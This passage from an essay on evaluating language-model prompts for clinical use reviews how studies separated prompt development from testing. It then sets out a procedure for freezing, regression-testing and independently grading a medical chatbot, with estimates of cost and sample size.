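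The test also used the same physicians as the development rounds. After the first round, each of the four picked the best summary from their own group of patients, and the team added these summaries to the prompt as few-shot examples, which is why the second round had 39 cases. The same physicians then graded the result, so the test can show that the prompt works on new patients, but not that it would satisfy other physicians. Only one physician rated each summary, so the study could not measure how much they disagreed. Carenzo and colleagues conclude that the approach is feasible and needs a larger study, which seems right.

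### What makes a test case new

An older pilot at an Irish hospital used outside graders but did not otherwise keep development and testing fully apart. *A pilot feasibility study comparing large language models in extracting key information* (Urquhart, Ryan and colleagues, 2024) summarised intensive-care stays with three models, using five stays to develop the prompt and six to evaluate it. Three clinicians commented on the summaries, and after each prompt edit the team regenerated all the earlier summaries to check that the change hadn't made them worse. Five other clinicians graded the final summaries without knowing which model had written them.

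However, the three clinicians from the development team ran each model three times on each evaluation case and passed on only the best summary. This can make a system look much better than it is. If a model writes an acceptable summary half the time, the best of three will be acceptable 87.5% of the time, but a hospital that runs it once will get a bad summary half the time. The selection doesn't undermine the pilot's unfavourable main finding that even the best model's selected summaries included only 41.5% of the events the clinicians considered important.

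The evaluation cases were also harder. Their notes averaged about 29,500 words, compared with 10,600 for the development cases, and three development cases had under 4,000. One patient also seems to have had an admission in each set. A model's mistakes about a patient's history could recur in both sets, so it's safer to keep all of a patient's records in the same one.

The last round of the question-list study by He and colleagues mixed six reused patients with three new ones, which allows a rough comparison of old and new cases. The strictest physician judged 74% of the questions valid, apparently for the reused patients, and 61% valid for the new ones. The other two physicians found nearly all the questions valid for both groups.

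The 13-point gap could mean that the rated questions in the prompt helped most with the patients they came from, or that the three new patients were harder to write questions for. He and colleagues could have separated these explanations by also running the previous prompt on the new patients. If it had scored 61% there too, the latest edits would have made no difference for them. The edits had little measurable effect even on the reused patients, so there was little improvement that could fail to carry over to new ones.

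Schuemie, Ostropolets and colleagues (2025) used a more thorough design in *Standardized patient profile review using large language models for case adjudication*. Their software, KEEPER, condenses a patient's coded diagnoses, prescriptions and tests into a short profile, which a language model uses to decide whether the patient really has a given disease. They developed the prompt on 358 patients with six possible diseases, hand-picked as difficult cases.

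The development set was large enough to show what each edit did. Under the first prompts, GPT-4 said yes to nearly everyone. A reminder that one recorded diagnosis isn't proof raised specificity from 19.4% to 83.1%, but sensitivity fell from 97.5% to 81.9%. Instructions on handling uncertainty brought sensitivity back up to 86.8%. Adding two few-shot examples then lowered both figures, so the team dropped the examples. It tested the chosen prompt on three other sets:

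| Patients | Diseases | Source | GPT-4 compared with human reviewers |
|---|---|---|---|
| 80, half of them likely cases | Four new ones | A hospital, new to the prompt | Similar |
| 80, half of them likely cases | The same four new ones | The insurance data used in development | Higher sensitivity, specificity at the low end |
| 150, chosen at random | The six from development | The insurance data used in development | Near-perfect specificity, sensitivity at the low end |

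A prompt that worked only for the original diseases would probably have failed on both sets of 80, and one that relied on quirks of the insurance data should have done worse at the hospital. The random sample tests the prompt on ordinary patients. GPT-4's specificity was higher on this sample than on the development set, presumably because the development cases were deliberately hard. Test scores can therefore be higher or lower than development scores for reasons unrelated to overfitting.

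The human benchmark has limits. For the insurance data, the correct answer was the majority decision of reviewers who saw the same short profiles, so GPT-4 could match it and still be wrong about the patient. The work also took 1,828 manual reviews, and Schuemie and colleagues note that these still covered only a handful of cases per disease.

The hospital-summary study by Small and colleagues tested its prompt on random cases with new raters. During six weeks of prompt development, team members kept journals of what they tried and how it turned out. The team then drew 100 random admissions lasting four to eight days, split evenly among three campuses. Residents who didn't know who had written each summary changed 31.5% of the text in the model's summaries and 44.8% in those written by physicians. The outside raters also found a weakness that remained after the six weeks of development: the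 model's summaries contained somewhat more false or unsupported statements than the physicians' did, even after the residents' editing.

### Re-testing and freezing

Saha and Edgcomb recommend making small edits, one at a time. After each edit, the team reruns the whole development set and goes back to the previous prompt if the results are worse. When further edits stop helping, the team *freezes* the prompt, meaning it stops changing the wording, the model version and the settings. The team runs the evaluation cases only after the freeze.

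Changing one thing at a time lets a team tell which edit caused a problem. The rule about undoing edits needs some judgement, because losing one case out of 20 may be chance, and the delivery company's rules for parcel appeals got better on new cases while their development score fell. A team might reasonably keep an edit that loses one unimportant answer if there is a good medical reason for the edit.

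Saha and Edgcomb's figures illustrate why the last step matters. Their prompt for detecting suicidal thoughts and self-injury was right on 95 of the 100 development notes, apparently with Llama 3.2, the small model they used during development. On the 200 evaluation notes, Llama 3.2 was right only 65% of the time. It wrongly flagged 5 of the 50 harmless development notes and about 70 of the 100 harmless evaluation notes.

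Overfitting may explain part of this drop. The team used the development notes to choose the score at which a note counts as positive, and that cut-off may not have suited the new notes. But a different language model wrote the evaluation notes, so distribution shift is just as plausible. The development figure may also come from a yes-or-no version of the prompt, while the 65% comes from a version with a seven-point scale. Whatever the cause, the development score was a very poor predictor of this model's performance on new notes.

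Llama 3.3, a much larger model, got 97.5% of the evaluation notes right with the same frozen prompt. A test result therefore applies only to the combination of prompt and model that was tested. This is a problem for hospitals that rent a model from a company, because the company may replace it. Carenzo and colleagues list version control and continued monitoring among the requirements for using their system in practice. A complete freeze also covers the few-shot examples, any separate filters and the library of reference texts.

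### What authors are expected to report

Readers can judge how separate development and testing were only if the authors describe both. Journals have checklists for reporting these details. *The TRIPOD-LLM reporting guideline for studies using large language models* (Gallifant, Afshar and colleagues, 2025) has 19 main items and 50 subitems, and explicitly covers prompt engineering, the writing and refining of prompts. MI-CLEAR-LLM is shorter, with six items that include the exact wording of the prompt, how the authors tested and optimised it, and whether the test data were independent. *MEDAI-LLM-SUMM*, a checklist for studies of medical summaries, requires experts to verify the outputs and authors to report how well the experts agreed.

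Many studies don't report their full prompts or the exact model version. Suh, Jeong and colleagues (2026), in *Insufficient reporting quality in large language model studies*, reviewed 246 radiology studies published by the end of 2024. Only 41.1% gave their prompts in full, and 27.6% gave the exact version of the model. *Multiturn Large Language Model–Based Conversational Agents for Patients With Cancer and Caregivers* covers eight chatbot studies, none of which published a complete prompt.

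In the radiology review, full prompts were less common after TRIPOD-LLM first appeared online in July 2024 (30.3%) than before (51.6%). This is weak evidence of whether the checklist works, because authors had probably written many of the later papers before they could have read it.

A checklist also can't make a test independent. Poser and colleagues disclosed that they had used the same 30 reports for both development and testing, so readers can see that the test was weak. The diabetes study by Guo and colleagues gives too little detail about its review for readers to judge its test in this way.

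### A procedure

None of the studies above did everything well, but their methods can be combined. The steps below use the earlier example of a chatbot that answers questions about medicines.

1. **List the kinds of case and the dangerous failures before writing a prompt.** The list might include drug interactions, overdoses, pregnancy, and questions from people who only want a word explained. Clinicians will think of more once they start reading outputs. The team can add these to the list with a date, so that it's clear which dangers it foresaw and which it found by chance.

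2. **Set the test cases aside.** Most should be a random sample of real questions, to give an overall failure rate. Rare emergencies need a separate, hand-picked group with its own score. All the questions from one patient go on the same side of the split. Published cases are risky, since the model may have met them in training.

3. **Log every comment, edit and version.** One entry might record that a pharmacist objected to output 14, which approved ibuprofen for a patient on warfarin, that an engineer added a rule about blood thinners and anti-inflammatory painkillers, and that this became version 6. The pharmacist should then confirm that the rule matches the objection.

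4. **Rerun a regression set after every edit.** A *regression set* is a collection of cases that the team uses to check whether an edit has broken something. It should contain past failures and answers that were already good. It also needs safe requests that a broad rule might block, such as "What does anticoagulant mean?" As Mitra and Mahmud's experiment suggests, this check can't replace a test on new cases.

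5. **Freeze the system and write down the pass mark.** The team might require 95% confidence that fewer than 5% of answers are unacceptable. With 300 random cases, this allows at most eight unacceptable answers. A system with a true failure rate of 2% would pass about 85% of the time. The team should also decide in advance what counts as unacceptable, and which dangerous errors would fail the system even if they happened once.

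6. **Test on the new cases with new reviewers.** The chatbot answers each question once, as it would for a patient, and nobody picks the best of several attempts. The reviewers should also grade some answers from the first version of the prompt to the same questions, without knowing which version wrote which. This shows how much the editing helped. If they grade some of the final version's answers to development questions too, the difference between old and new questions gives a rough measure of overfitting.

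7. **Treat the test set as development data once it has led to a repair.** The failed cases go into the regression set, and the next test uses new ones. The team can still report the first result, which remains a valid measurement of the version that failed.

8. **Test again after a change.** This includes a new model version, an edit to the prompt and a new group of patients. Rerunning the regression set is a quick first check, but those cases have already influenced the prompt, so a fresh sample has to follow. For a minor change, the sample might be smaller.

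If new reviewers reject more answers than the development team did, the chatbot may be worse on new questions, or the reviewers may just be stricter. Having them also grade some development answers, as in step 6, helps to distinguish these explanations. Assigning three reviewers to each case would also reveal most disagreements about the rules.

### What it costs

Evaluating a case took about ten minutes at Imperial. Poser and colleagues' staff worked at the same rate, taking about five hours for 30 reports, and Small and colleagues gave their raters ten minutes with each patient's record. At that pace, one clinician needs 50 hours to grade 300 cases. Three clinicians who each grade all 300 need 150 hours in total, enough time for 600 quarter-hour appointments. Schuemie and colleagues give US$100 as a typical price for a manual chart review, so the same test would cost about $30,000 with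 one clinician and $90,000 with three.

Review time depends heavily on the task. A clinician can check a short answer about storing tablets in a minute or two. The longest set of notes in the Irish pilot had 61,006 words, which would take about four hours to read at 250 words a minute.

Not every case needs three clinicians. If one clinician grades 240 cases and three each grade the other 60, grading takes 70 hours in total. The team can still estimate the failure rate from all 300 cases, and use the 60 shared cases to measure how often the clinicians agree. Grading the first version's answers to the same questions as well should less than double the time if most of the ten minutes per case is spent reading the record.

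Repeated testing may be the larger burden. If a prompt fails the formal test and the team repairs it, they have to find and grade another test set. It therefore makes sense to run the formal test late, after the regression set has stopped revealing unexpected failures.

### A version for small teams

A small team could fairly object that it doesn't have the time or the cases to do any of this. A clinic with two interested doctors doesn't have 50 spare hours, and the time it does have comes out of patient care. Holding cases back also leaves fewer to learn from, which is a problem when there are only 50 in total. Insisting on the full procedure could also do harm if it means doctors keep writing every summary themselves at the end of a long shift instead of using a lightly tested tool.

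But the objection applies mainly to the number of cases and readers. It takes little effort to keep a log, split cases by patient, leave the answer scale unchanged, set the pass mark in advance and run the model only once per case. These practices would have made the Imperial and Irish results easier to interpret, even with no extra patients.

As a minimum for local testing, Saha and Edgcomb suggest using at least 100 notes, labelled independently by two clinicians, with a pass mark set beforehand. At ten minutes per note, the labelling would take the two clinicians about 33 hours in total. For detecting self-harm, the paper gives a sensitivity of at least 85% as an example. A team should check how many of its 100 notes are positive before relying on its sensitivity result. If there are only 20, finding 17 of them gives exactly 85%, but the true sensitivity could be anywhere from about 64%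 to 95%. Saha and Edgcomb also recommend a kappa of at least 0.70 between the two clinicians, which is higher than the 0.589 that the clinicians in the mental-health project reached on the crisis check.

A still smaller test might use 60 new cases. One clinician from outside the team grades all of them and a second grades 20, which takes a little over 13 hours. If there are no failures, the upper limit on the failure rate is about 5%. A strict pass mark doesn't suit so few cases. A system with a true failure rate of 2% has only a 30% chance of having no failures in 60 cases, so a team that requires an upper limit of 5% will usually reject a good system. Requiring 10% instead allows one failure, and the same system would pass about two-thirds of the time.

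A limit of 10% is too loose for a chatbot that answers patients directly, but it may be acceptable for a tool whose drafts a clinician reads and corrects before use. The small team could start with the drafting tool and treat ordinary use as a continuing test. Each week, it would record how much clinicians changed the drafts and add the serious errors to the regression set.

Clinicians will miss some errors when they correct drafts, especially when they are busy. The residents in Small and colleagues' study had ten minutes to read each record and three minutes to edit each summary, and they missed some false statements. A second clinician should therefore check a few randomly chosen drafts after the first has approved them.
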